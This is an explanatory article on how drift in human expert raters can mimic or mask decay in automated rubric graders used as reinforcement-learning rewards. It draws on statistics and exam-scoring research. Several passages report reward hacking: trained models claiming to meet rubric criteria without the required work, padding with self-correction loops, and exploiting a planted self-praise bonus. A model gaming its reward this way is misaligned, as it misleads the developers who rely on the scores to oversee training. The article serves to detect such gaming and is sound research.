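# Rater drift, anchoring and blinding when experts grade successive training checkpoints

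## Why experts grade a model's outputs again during training

Rater drift is a change over time in how strictly or consistently a human judge scores, or in how they use the scale. It matters in language model training when specialists grade a model's outputs at intervals to check that an automated judge, whose scores steer the training, still scores as a specialist would. If the specialists' standards shift between gradings, this check can wrongly flag a sound automated judge or miss a faulty one. Few researchers have measured rater drift in this setting, so much of the relevant evidence comes from essay scoring, classroom observation, clinical trials and the evaluation of AI systems already in use.

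Here, "grader" means the automated judge, usually a language model working from a written list of criteria, and "expert" means the human specialist.

### How a rubric grader supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics or programming, a simple script can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. For questions without an answer key, such as one about a patient's symptoms, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria specific to the question, and have a language model apply it.

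Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual arithmetic. Each criterion carries a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The grader reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and returns a yes or no for every criterion. The reward is then

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided, minus signs dropped) / (sum of all weights, minus signs dropped)

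which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for advising a follow-up visit and −2 for inventing a reference. An answer that names the drug, omits the follow-up and invents nothing earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. In the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average of its group. Answers above the average became more likely, answers below it less likely.

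Experts could give these marks themselves, but a training run needs far too many. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader. Because of cost and speed, they used human experts only for the final evaluation, which took 225 hours.

### Why early agreement may not last

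A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) saved and tested a checkpoint every 50 steps in its main runs, which lasted 300 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated one every 25 steps. Since every checkpoint can answer the same questions, a series of them shows how the outputs change during training.

The grader often stays the same for the whole run, while the outputs move towards whatever it rewards. Developers tend to choose a grader by its performance on early outputs. In *Eat Your Precision*, for example, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose from five candidate graders by comparing each one's judgments with those of three stronger models, using 40 answers that the model being trained gave before training.

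A check of this kind can miss an error that later becomes important. Suppose the grader wrongly credits a certain kind of answer that the untrained model almost never writes. A sample of early outputs will contain few or no such answers, so the grader will look accurate. During training, the model occasionally produces one, the grader gives it a high reward, and the update makes similar answers more likely. By a late checkpoint, they may make up much of the sample. Researchers call this reward hacking. The reward rises because of the grader's errors or gaps in the rubric, while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls.

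*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that as training proceeded, one model's answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric, even where the derivation or explanation that the question asked for was missing. The grader could give such answers high scores. By step 600, all eight answers in a group received full marks for 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric score no longer distinguished between those answers. In mathematics, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier rubric method rewarded visible effort such as re-checking. On one competition test, 48.1% of the resulting model's solutions looped through self-correction, often without finishing.

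Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors grew from checkpoint to checkpoint. They trained the same model separately with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that a panel of three more capable models unanimously rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Grader decay, a real loss of accuracy on outputs from later checkpoints, therefore seems to depend heavily on the grader. Results were consistent with this on an outside test, HealthBench, which is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.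 The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

The reference in most of these measurements was another language model, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that their panel shares some blind spots with the graders under study, which is the main reason for bringing in experts. They also checked the graders against specialists, who gave pass-or-fail labels to 3,170 science items and 3,220 medical ones, an item being one criterion applied to one answer. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a score for the passes and a score for the fails, each penalising both false alarms and misses, and runs here from 0 to 100. The weak grader scored 74.5 in science and 76.3 in medicine, and the strong one scored 80.1 and 80.2.

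The labelled answers, though, came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from any of the checkpoints. The check is evidence that the graders are generally competent, but it cannot show whether their agreement with experts fell as training went on. It also did little to predict how the graders would behave in training, since two that scored four to six points apart on the experts' labels behaved very differently once a model had trained against them.

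### The re-validation campaign

In a re-validation campaign, experts repeat their check as training proceeds, grading the outputs the model is producing at the time.

1. At a chosen checkpoint, the developers have the model answer a set of questions, preferably the same set each time.
2. The grader scores the answers with the rubric and instructions that it uses in training.
3. Experts score the same answers on the same rubric. One block of this work, such as a day or a fortnight's batch, is a session.
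4. The developers compute the gap, meaning the grader's mean score minus the experts' mean score, and the agreement between individual verdicts.
5. Some days or weeks later they do it all again with a new checkpoint, and compare.

The gap between the reward and human ratings can be large from the start. In *CogEvol* (2026), where a model generates pages for learners, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25 on the same 128 pages, a gap of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pages came from a small model before reinforcement learning and from a large one, so the figure describes a mixed sample and does not show a trend. A steady gap need not do much harm, because the algorithm described above compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the comparison. A gap that widens from one checkpoint to the next is more worrying, because it may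 mean that the model is being rewarded for something the experts do not credit.

Graders can also agree on which responses are worse but disagree on how bad each one is. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three people rated 150 responses for harmfulness, and the automated judge matched their ranking of the responses better than their scores. A campaign that reported only a correlation would miss a disagreement about severity.

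For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which grader and expert give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), corrects this for chance. Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if grader and expert each kept their own overall rate of yes and no but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

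The counts below come from *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained a model to act as a customer and provoke a flight-booking assistant into breaking rules. For four of the rules, a grader decided whether the assistant had broken each one. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample by hand.

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
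| Grader: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Grader: no violation | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The grader and the people agree on 82 of 207 items, or 39.6%. Chance would give 34.1%, so kappa is only 0.084. The two people agreed almost perfectly (0.985). The grader was often wrong but consistent, and in a separate test its repeated runs gave the same label more than 90% of the time. Its error grew under one of the training algorithms. Across checkpoints, its reports of bookings changed without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a rule-based check confirmed none of these violations.

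Kappa can be misleading during a campaign because it depends on how common each verdict is, so it can change even when the rate of agreement doesn't. If a grader and an expert agree on 90% of items and each passes half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If they still agree on 90% but each passes 90% of the items, as may happen late in a successful run, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44.

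Published grading campaigns with several separate expert sessions are hard to find. Among rubric-trained models, the closest example is a study by Xie and colleagues, who compared their grader with two of the paper's authors on 664 rubric items from outputs between training steps 20 and 200. Agreement was 89.3%, with a kappa of 0.76. For research plans, which leave more room for opinion, the highest agreement Goel and colleagues report between a model judge and experts was 75.3%, with a kappa of 0.44. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares only the models from the start and end of a run. A majority of four model judges preferred the trained model's answer on 63.3% of 150 questions, while two of the three non-specialist human annotators preferred it on 51.3% and 54.7%.

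Even before rubric graders existed, developers collected new human judgments as their models changed. Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) gave paid crowdworkers updated models to judge about once a week for about five weeks. Touvron and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) gathered weekly batches of human comparisons on their latest models because the accuracy of a reward model (a scoring model trained on such comparisons) "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar outputs. Both teams used the judgments mainly as training data, whereas a re-validation campaign uses them as a standard for comparison.

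### The measurement equation

A yardstick has to keep its length. What that requires of an expert is easier to see if each score is written as a sum:

score = quality + severity + noise

Quality is the score the answer deserves under the rubric. Severity is how strict the expert is, regardless of the answer's quality. It is negative for a strict expert and positive for a lenient one, so an expert who habitually takes off 0.05 has a severity of −0.05. Noise is variation without pattern from one answer to the next, such as the effect of misreading a sentence.

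Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also write the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They then deliberately added bias to the reward so that they could observe its effect. In one experiment, they gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers that praised themselves and also recorded the score without the bonus. The difference between the two scores at each training step showed when the model had begun to exploit the bonus. Across several kinds of planted bias, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478.

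The subtraction works because the same judging model, with the same instructions, produces the clean score at every step. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also used a single judging model, with its randomness set to the minimum, to score the responses of 16 checkpoints of one model on the same 76 tasks. Such a judge may be wrong, but it would score a given answer almost the same way at the first checkpoint as at the last.

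An expert may grade more or less severely from one session to the next, and a larger sample does not correct for this. If the noise on a single score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.02, and the mean of 400 has a standard error of 0.01. Averaging does not reduce the effect of severity, because it shifts every score in the same direction. Comparing the gap at one checkpoint with the gap at the next therefore relies on the unstated assumption that the experts were equally severe in both sessions.

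Bai and colleagues warned that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved in quality, which complicates any comparison between early and late models. When the preference scores in one comparison were closer together than in an earlier experiment, they listed a change in the workers' expectations as one possible cause, since most of the workers had by then grown used to better models. Those crowdworkers were choosing between two responses, and experts marking against a rubric may be more consistent. But if the experts become harsher between two sessions, shifting from 0 to −0.05, the gap between their scores and the grader's widens by 0.05 even though the grader hasn't changed, just as it would if the grader had become too generous by that amount.

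## How a shift in the experts can look like a failing grader, or hide one

The ambiguity follows from the arithmetic of the gap. Let b(t) be the grader's bias at checkpoint t, meaning the average amount by which it over-scores that checkpoint's outputs. Let s(t) be the experts' average severity in the session where they grade those outputs, negative when they are strict. With enough outputs for the noise to average out,

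grader's mean score = quality(t) + b(t)

experts' mean score = quality(t) + s(t)

gap(t) = b(t) − s(t)

The gap is useful because quality cancels, so improvement in the model doesn't change it. But the gap depends only on the difference between bias and severity, so if it widens by 0.2, the cause may be a more generous grader, stricter experts or some of each. Looking at the two means separately doesn't show which, because each checkpoint supplies two means and leaves three unknowns. Adding a constant to both b and s and subtracting it from quality reproduces both means exactly.

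Explaining a change in the gap requires assuming that one of the terms stays constant. Developers who read a widening gap as grader decay are assuming that s does. Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used the same comparison to look for changes in the human raters instead. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) examined whether changes in agreement between human essay raters and e-rater, the company's automated scoring engine, could reveal changes in the human scoring. It concluded that monitoring the discrepancies helps to keep the meaning of the scores consistent. Assuming that the machine's bias, b, is constant is easier to defend there, because test-takers do not write thousands of essays and adjust after every e-rater score. A model in reinforcement learning does something very like that,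 so b may well change, but this doesn't show that s stays constant.

### A widening gap with an unchanged grader

Suppose developers check their grader at five checkpoints, with one session per checkpoint. In each session, experts grade 200 of that checkpoint's outputs from 1 to 5, with one expert per output, and the grader scores the same outputs on the same scale.

| Checkpoint and session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
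|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's mean | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Experts' mean | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the observed rise of 0.4. If the difference between the grader's and expert's scores on a single output has a standard deviation of 1, the average gap in one session has a standard error of about 0.07, and the change in that gap from the first session to the last has a standard error of 0.10. The rise is four times that standard error, but a significance test can't identify what caused it.

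If the experts' standard did not change, quality rose from 3.0 to 3.4 while the grader's bias grew from 0.1 to 0.5, so half of the improvement in the grader's scores is spurious. But the same table would result if the grader's bias had stayed at 0.1 and the experts had become a tenth of a point stricter at each session. The change in the experts would then mimic a failing grader, and quality would have risen from 3.0 to 3.8, twice the increase in the first case.

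If the grader has really decayed, the developers should stop the run or replace the grader, and perhaps go back to an earlier checkpoint. If drift in the experts only mimics decay, those steps would throw away a sound grader and some real progress. Retuning the grader to the latest expert scores would be even worse, because it would build the experts' drift into the reward.

Having a second expert grade each output would help only if the two experts drifted differently. Zhang and Esposito (2026) ran into this problem in *Reliability of AI Agents*, where human reviewers scored a deployed interviewing agent. A real improvement in the agent disappeared from the raw scores when a stricter reviewer joined. Zhang and Esposito could adjust for the difference between reviewers, but a drift shared by both reviewers would have been "indistinguishable from movement in the agent".

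Reading the disputed outputs is of limited help in telling a failing grader from a shift in the experts. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases in which their graders had credited a criterion that the reference panel unanimously rejected. In the largest group, 32.9% of cases, the criterion demanded two things and the answer supplied only one. The mix of errors barely changed during training, but there were more of them under the weak grader. An expert who accepted half-met criteria in the first session and refused them in the fifth would produce the same kind of disputed item. To tell the two causes apart, the developers would need to know how that expert would have marked the late answers by the early standard.

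### A flat gap with a failing grader

If the grader's bias grows from 0.1 to 0.4 over the campaign while the experts become 0.3 more lenient, the gap between them is 0.1 at both the start (0.1 − 0) and the end (0.4 − 0.3). If the true quality stays at 3.2, the grader's mean rises from 3.3 to 3.6 and the experts' mean from 3.2 to 3.5, so the experts appear to confirm an improvement that didn't happen.

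This error, called masking, is probably the more dangerous one, because nobody has a reason to investigate a flat gap. The two shifts don't have to match exactly. If the grader becomes 0.4 more lenient and the experts 0.3, the gap widens by only 0.1, about one standard error in the example above.

The two shifts could coincide by accident or have a common cause. If the grader rewards a confident tone, for example, and experts gradually come to find that tone persuasive, both will over-score the later outputs. No published campaign appears to have tested this directly.

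A shared rubric can have a similar effect without any change in the experts. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their strong grader, language-model judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while language-model judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise and less relevant, and they contained more factual errors. Experts who marked strictly by the same rubric would presumably have sided with the grader, so the gap would have stayed flat. The equation's s doesn't shift in this case, because "quality" there means the score an answer deserves under the rubric. The problem is what the rubric leaves out.

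### The same problem with pass-or-fail verdicts

Many campaigns collect pass/fail verdicts instead of scores, and severity is then the cut-off for passing. Suppose output quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the grader and the experts both pass anything above 0. Both then pass half of the outputs, and they agree on every output.

If the experts' cut-off now moves to 0.3, every output with a quality between 0 and 0.3 passes the grader and fails the experts. That band holds 11.8% of a standard normal distribution, so agreement falls to 88.2%, with about 24 disputed outputs in a sample of 200. The grader still passes 50% and the experts now pass 38.2%, which makes the agreement expected by chance

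0.5 × 0.382 + 0.5 × 0.618 = 0.5

and kappa (0.882 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.76. The grader has not changed. A developer who had set a minimum kappa of 0.8 would reject it all the same.

The fall in the experts' pass rate shows that they were the ones who shifted only if the model has not changed. Suppose instead that the model improves by 0.3 and the experts raise their cut-off by 0.3. The grader's pass rate rises to 61.8% and the experts' stays at 50%. Both pass rates, and every cell of the two-by-two table of verdicts, would be the same if the model and the experts had not changed and the grader had lowered its own cut-off to −0.3.

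A shift in the experts can also hide a failing grader. If the grader and the experts both lower their cut-off to −0.3, they still agree on every output, so kappa stays at 1, but the pass rate rises from 50% to 61.8% with no gain in quality.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so real progress can lower it further. With the experts' cut-off at 0.3 and the grader's at 0, an improvement of two standard deviations in the model would raise agreement to 97.8% but reduce kappa to 0.67. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which three people checked recordings of simulated control failures, is an extreme case, with 98.1% of the verdicts in one category. It recommends relying on raw agreement and the distribution of verdicts, and treating kappa as a conservative lower bound.

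### When experts become less consistent

Experts can also become more erratic without becoming stricter or more lenient on average. Write an expert's score as T + e, where T is the score that this expert would give an output on average over many fresh attempts, and e is the noise in one attempt. Reliability is the share of the variance in the expert's scores that comes from T:

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of e)

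Because the noise has nothing to do with the grader's scores, it leaves their covariance with the expert's scores unchanged. It does increase the standard deviation of the expert's scores, by a factor of 1/√reliability, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Hence

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where the true correlation is the one between the grader's scores and T. Statisticians call the effect attenuation. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), citing Charles Spearman, uses it to work out the highest correlation with human ratings that an ideal model could reach.

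If the reliability of the experts' scores falls from 0.81 to 0.64, its square root falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the observed correlation between grader and experts drops by a ninth. A grader with a true correlation of 0.80 would appear to slip from 0.72 to 0.64. The noise averages to zero, so the mean gap between grader and experts does not change. A uniform shift in the experts' severity changes the gap but not the correlation, which is a good reason to report both.

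Agreement with human annotators does seem to behave this way across tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 text-labelling studies and split them by how well the human coders agreed with one another. In the seven more reliable studies, agreement among people averaged 0.61, and agreement between people and each language model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, agreement among people averaged 0.28, and agreement with the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The formula predicts that agreement with the models would fall to about 68% of its original level, since √(0.28/0.61) = 0.68. The bottom of the range fell to 62% and the top to 69%. The match is only suggestive, because the statistic was not an ordinary correlation and texts that confuse people may also confuse models. The comparison is also between different tasks,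 not between sessions with the same experts.

Evidence that people lose accuracy as they work comes from simpler jobs. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined records of paid annotators labelling small photographs and found nine who had passed the attention checks but still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. These nine were identified by their decline, so they show that attention checks can miss the problem but are little evidence of how common it is.

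Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Specificity alone doesn't show whether the later readings were more erratic or the radiologists applied a lower threshold for suspicion, in which case they would also have caught more cancers.

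One complication with training checkpoints is that reliability depends on the outputs as well as on the expert. If later outputs are closer to each other in quality, the variance of T shrinks and the same amount of noise lowers reliability more. A fall of about 35% in the standard deviation of quality would take reliability from 0.81 to 0.64 with no change in the expert. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), on judging whether two database entries describe the same thing, shows how large the effect may be. The correlation between people and language-model judges was 0.78 to 0.87 on pairs that did not match, but only 0.23 to 0.41 on pairs that did, where people gave uniformly high scores. The paper points out that low spread alone would reduce the correlation, though the judges may also have been biased on the matching pairs.

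The other complication is that random errors don't cancel out at the end of a scale. Suppose that 90% of outputs deserve to pass and a tired expert reverses one verdict in ten at random. The expert's pass rate falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Late in a successful run, careless experts can therefore appear to have become stricter, which widens the gap between them and the grader.

### When the grader's model version changes

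So far, a change in b has meant that a fixed grader met new kinds of output. The grader itself may also change, if the developers upgrade it or if it runs on an outside company's servers and the company updates the model. The bias then has two parts, d(t) for decay on new outputs and v(t) for the version in use:

gap(t) = d(t) + v(t) − s(t)

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured v in an audit whose hypotheses and analysis plan were fixed in advance. Twelve language models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions.

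| Older → newer version | Change in mean score, same essays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, and they went in different directions, even within the Sonnet line. Scaled proportionally, 133 points is 0.53 on the running example's scale from 1 to 5. If the grader in that example had been decaying and had switched to a version that much stricter before the fourth session, the last two gaps would have been about −0.13 and −0.03 instead of 0.4 and 0.5. A developer looking only at the final session would have concluded that the grader and the experts agreed almost perfectly.

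Sunkavalli had predicted that version changes would be silent, shifting severity while agreement with human scores stayed the same, but the data refuted this. In four of the five pairs, quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, clearly moved. It fell by roughly 0.11 for the stricter Sonnet and rose by roughly 0.15 for the more lenient Nova, whose predecessor had scored far below the human reference. Tracking this statistic may well reveal a version change, but it will not show how large the shift in severity was. Ordinary correlation is much worse at detecting such changes. All twelve models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, though the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average.

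The audit used models hosted on one platform, so a change in the serving software could explain part of any difference. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by running fixed copies of openly available models on a fixed set of machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed proposals, but on the wider set the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

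Mistral-Small changed differently, in that version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. During training, such a grader would do more harm than one that had only become lenient, because identical scores give the algorithm nothing to compare. The scores did not collapse this way when the same model judged code reviews, so a check on one kind of output may not apply to another.

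A change of instructions can matter as much as a change of model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, re-scored about 1,500 chatbot answers with a different Gemini version and found that mean scores changed by −0.01 to +0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the criterion. Giving the original version a stricter prompt lowered most of these means, by up to 0.15. On a set of summaries, the stricter prompt lowered mean scores by up to 0.23. Newer versions also aren't reliably more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain from one release to the next among the MiniMax models they tested.

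Of the three terms, v is the easiest to isolate. The developers can keep the first session's outputs and have the current grader score them again. Because the outputs are the same, any difference in scores beyond the grader's usual run-to-run variation comes from the grader. Li builds an alarm on this principle, comparing new machine scores with stored human labels, and acknowledges that it relies on those labels remaining a valid standard. Measuring s requires the experts to grade old outputs again.

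### The pattern each cause leaves

The table below shows the effect of each cause separately, assuming the grader and experts agreed well at first. The last column is available only if two or more experts grade some of the same outputs, which they didn't in the running example. Even with that column, the pattern is the same whether the grader became uniformly more lenient or the experts all became stricter together. If the grader got worse on only certain outputs, the correlation should also fall, but it would fall too if the experts became stricter about only certain faults.

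| Cause | Gap | Agreement between grader and experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader over-scores all later outputs equally | Widens | Fewer matching verdicts; correlation unchanged | Unchanged |
| All experts become equally stricter | Widens | Fewer matching verdicts; correlation unchanged | Unchanged |
| One expert becomes stricter | Widens in proportion to that expert's share of the outputs | Falls | Fewer matching verdicts |
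| Grader and experts become equally more lenient | Flat | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Experts become less consistent | Flat, except near the end of the scale | Falls | Falls |
| New grader version, uniformly stricter or more lenient | Jumps when the version changes | Verdicts may match more or less often; correlation unchanged | Unchanged |
| New grader version gives nearly everything one score | May move either way | Correlation collapses | Unchanged |
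| Later outputs are more alike in quality | Flat | Correlation falls | Correlation falls |
| Nearly all later outputs pass | Flat | Percent agreement stays high; kappa falls | Percent agreement stays high; kappa falls |

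## Fatigue, practice and slow changes in how strictly experts grade

Most of what researchers know about changes in human scoring comes from examinations, where a marker who is stricter in the second week than in the first treats some candidates unfairly. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished two problems. Raters may move away from the agreed criteria during a scoring session, and may apply them differently from one session to the next.

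Changes in how experts grade from one session to the next threaten a re-validation campaign more directly than changes within a session, because the developers compare session averages. Changes within a session do less harm if the sessions are equally long, since they then affect each average about equally. But if experts grade 50 outputs at the first checkpoint and 200 at the fifth, tiredness will affect the fifth average more and may look like a change between checkpoints.

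### Six forms of drift

Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, described three pairs of effects: primacy and recency, practice and fatigue, and differential centrality and extremism. In a later report, *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (2007), Wolfe, Myford and other colleagues used the plainer categories of changes in severity, accuracy and the use of individual score categories. The three pairs fit these categories if primacy means that raters favour the items they score first and recency means that they favour those they score last.

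| Form | What happens to the expert's scores | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | Early outputs get the kinder marks, so the expert becomes stricter | Widens |
| Recency | Late outputs get the kinder marks, so the expert becomes more lenient | Narrows, or stays flat while the grader decays |
| Practice | Errors become smaller | Flat, unless the early errors leaned one way |
| Fatigue | Errors become larger | Flat in mid-scale; widens when nearly all outputs deserve top marks |
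| Differential centrality | Scores bunch towards the middle of the scale | Widens for good outputs, narrows for poor ones |
| Differential extremism | Scores spread towards the ends of the scale | Narrows for good outputs, widens for poor ones |

Centrality can change the gap between the grader's and the expert's scores even when the expert's habit stays the same. Suppose an expert always moves scores a fifth of the way towards 3, the middle of a 1-to-5 scale. An output that deserves 2 gets 2.2, and one that deserves 4 gets 3.8. If the model improves from 2 to 4 during the run and the grader scores it perfectly, the gap (grader minus expert) goes from −0.2 to +0.2. This rise of 0.4 is as large as the one in the five-checkpoint example above.

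Wolfe, Moulder and Myford used simulated ratings to test whether a Rasch model, which estimates raters' severity together with the quality of what they rate, could identify drifting raters. The model was useful for detecting primacy, recency and both changes in scale use, particularly when the effects were moderate or larger. For practice and fatigue, it had a better than even chance of detecting drift only when the effects were very large. False alarms occurred at about the expected rate. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring*, relays the criticism that each simulation contained only one pattern of drift, whereas in a real campaign one expert may tire while another becomes more lenient.

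Fatigue is probably hard to detect because it changes the spread of the scores more than their average. If an expert's scores have a variance of 1, with 0.81 from real differences between outputs and 0.19 from noise, doubling the noise variance raises the total only to 1.19. With 100 outputs in each of two sessions, the ratio of the two variances has a standard error of about 20%, so the developers could easily attribute the increase to chance. A shift in severity of 0.44, the standard deviation of the original noise, would move the average by about three standard errors. The extra noise still matters because it lowers the expert's reliability from 0.81 to 0.68, which is enough to reduce an observed correlation with the grader from 0.72 to 0.66.

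### Tired experts and practised ones

Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) found that people scoring English essays wrote significantly more comments on the first 12 essays than on the last 16. Scores also varied, and Mahshanian and Shahnazari attributed this to fatigue, based on a questionnaire. The decline in comments could also reflect practice, since raters who have learned the criteria may need fewer notes.

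If experts in a campaign do read less closely as they tire, the effect on the gap depends on what they miss. With the drug-advice rubric from the first section, an expert who overlooks the follow-up advice takes 0.3 off the score, while one who overlooks an invented reference adds 0.2. Outputs from later checkpoints usually meet more of the desired criteria, so a tired expert has more to miss, which would widen the gap. But if those outputs also contain subtle faults that the grader misses, a tired expert may miss them too, and the gap will stay flat.

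Time of day had little effect on raters' accuracy in a large American school testing programme. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, reports that evening raters' errors were 0.012 points larger than day raters' on a scale from 0 to 2. Evening shifts were shorter, at 3.75 hours against 6.5, so long hours of scoring cannot explain the difference, though some evening raters may have arrived tired from other work.

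Practice can shift average scores as well as make them more consistent. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) analysed quality checks on people marking England's 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds. An expert panel had already set "true" marks for the scripts. On the shorter writing task, new markers at first averaged 0.9 of a mark below the true marks, and experienced markers 0.4 below. Both groups had moved closer to the true marks by the fifth check, with new markers half a mark more lenient and experienced markers a quarter of a mark. Most of the other changes over time were not statistically significant. The markers knew about the checks and could lose their jobs over them, so they may have taken more care than usual.

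If experts grading checkpoints improved in the same way, the gap would narrow by up to half a mark. That would hide the fact that a grader had become half a mark more generous over the same sessions, even though the experts had become more accurate.

It is uncertain how long such a settling-in period lasts, but its length matters in a campaign because the first session is the baseline for all the others. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers scoring responses to a language test. In their first session, before they were trained or saw the rubric, their severity and consistency were already typical of working raters. Davis suggests that the example responses they received may have been enough guidance. Training then improved their agreement, but further experience changed their scoring patterns little.

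### Drift among examination markers

Researchers have studied raters during live scoring of the Advanced Placement English literature examination, which American high-school students take for college credit. Each essay normally receives a single rating, so a change in a rater's scores could reflect a better or worse batch of essays. For the 2007 report, a panel of highly experienced raters therefore agreed on scores for benchmark essays, and the researchers distributed copies among the ordinary ones. They also recorded when each rater started and finished a packet. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed ratings from the 2002 examination. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate during scoring, and others changed how they used the score categories.

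Changes in severity can also appear within days. Congdon and McQueen, whose study Park reviews, followed 16 raters as they scored 8,285 elementary-school students over seven days. Severity differed significantly between raters, and also from day to day for the same rater. In a three-month study of a clinical skills test, McKinley and Boulet found significant drift even among some raters they had considered stable. Harik and colleagues, also in Park's review, found that estimates of a rater's severity helped to correct scores for a month or two, but after five or six months they were ineffective or even made the scores less accurate. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014 and found that their severity and consistency were too unstable to predict easily from one administration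 to the next.

Experience does not seem to prevent drift. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novices, experienced markers and team leaders who marked English essays. According to Palermo's summary, the three groups had similar overall accuracy and changed in similar ways over time, but the accuracy of individual markers varied significantly. Developers therefore can't assume that senior specialists will hold a steadier standard than junior ones.

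### Why large scoring pools look stable

Many of these studies report statistically significant changes, but such changes can still be small. *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) provides the best evidence that drift can be negligible. It tracked scoring in an American testing programme each year from 2016 to 2018, using responses that experts had already scored. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable, and raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter about some traits and moderately more lenient about others. Measurement Incorporated, the scoring company where all three authors worked, reports that the combined drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

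This is reassuring for the students but less so for a campaign. A student's final score combines many items, and drift on one trait can offset drift on another. Drift is not offset this way in the gap if the rubric concentrates on the drifting trait. The moderate change on some essay traits is therefore more relevant to checkpoint grading than the one-point figure.

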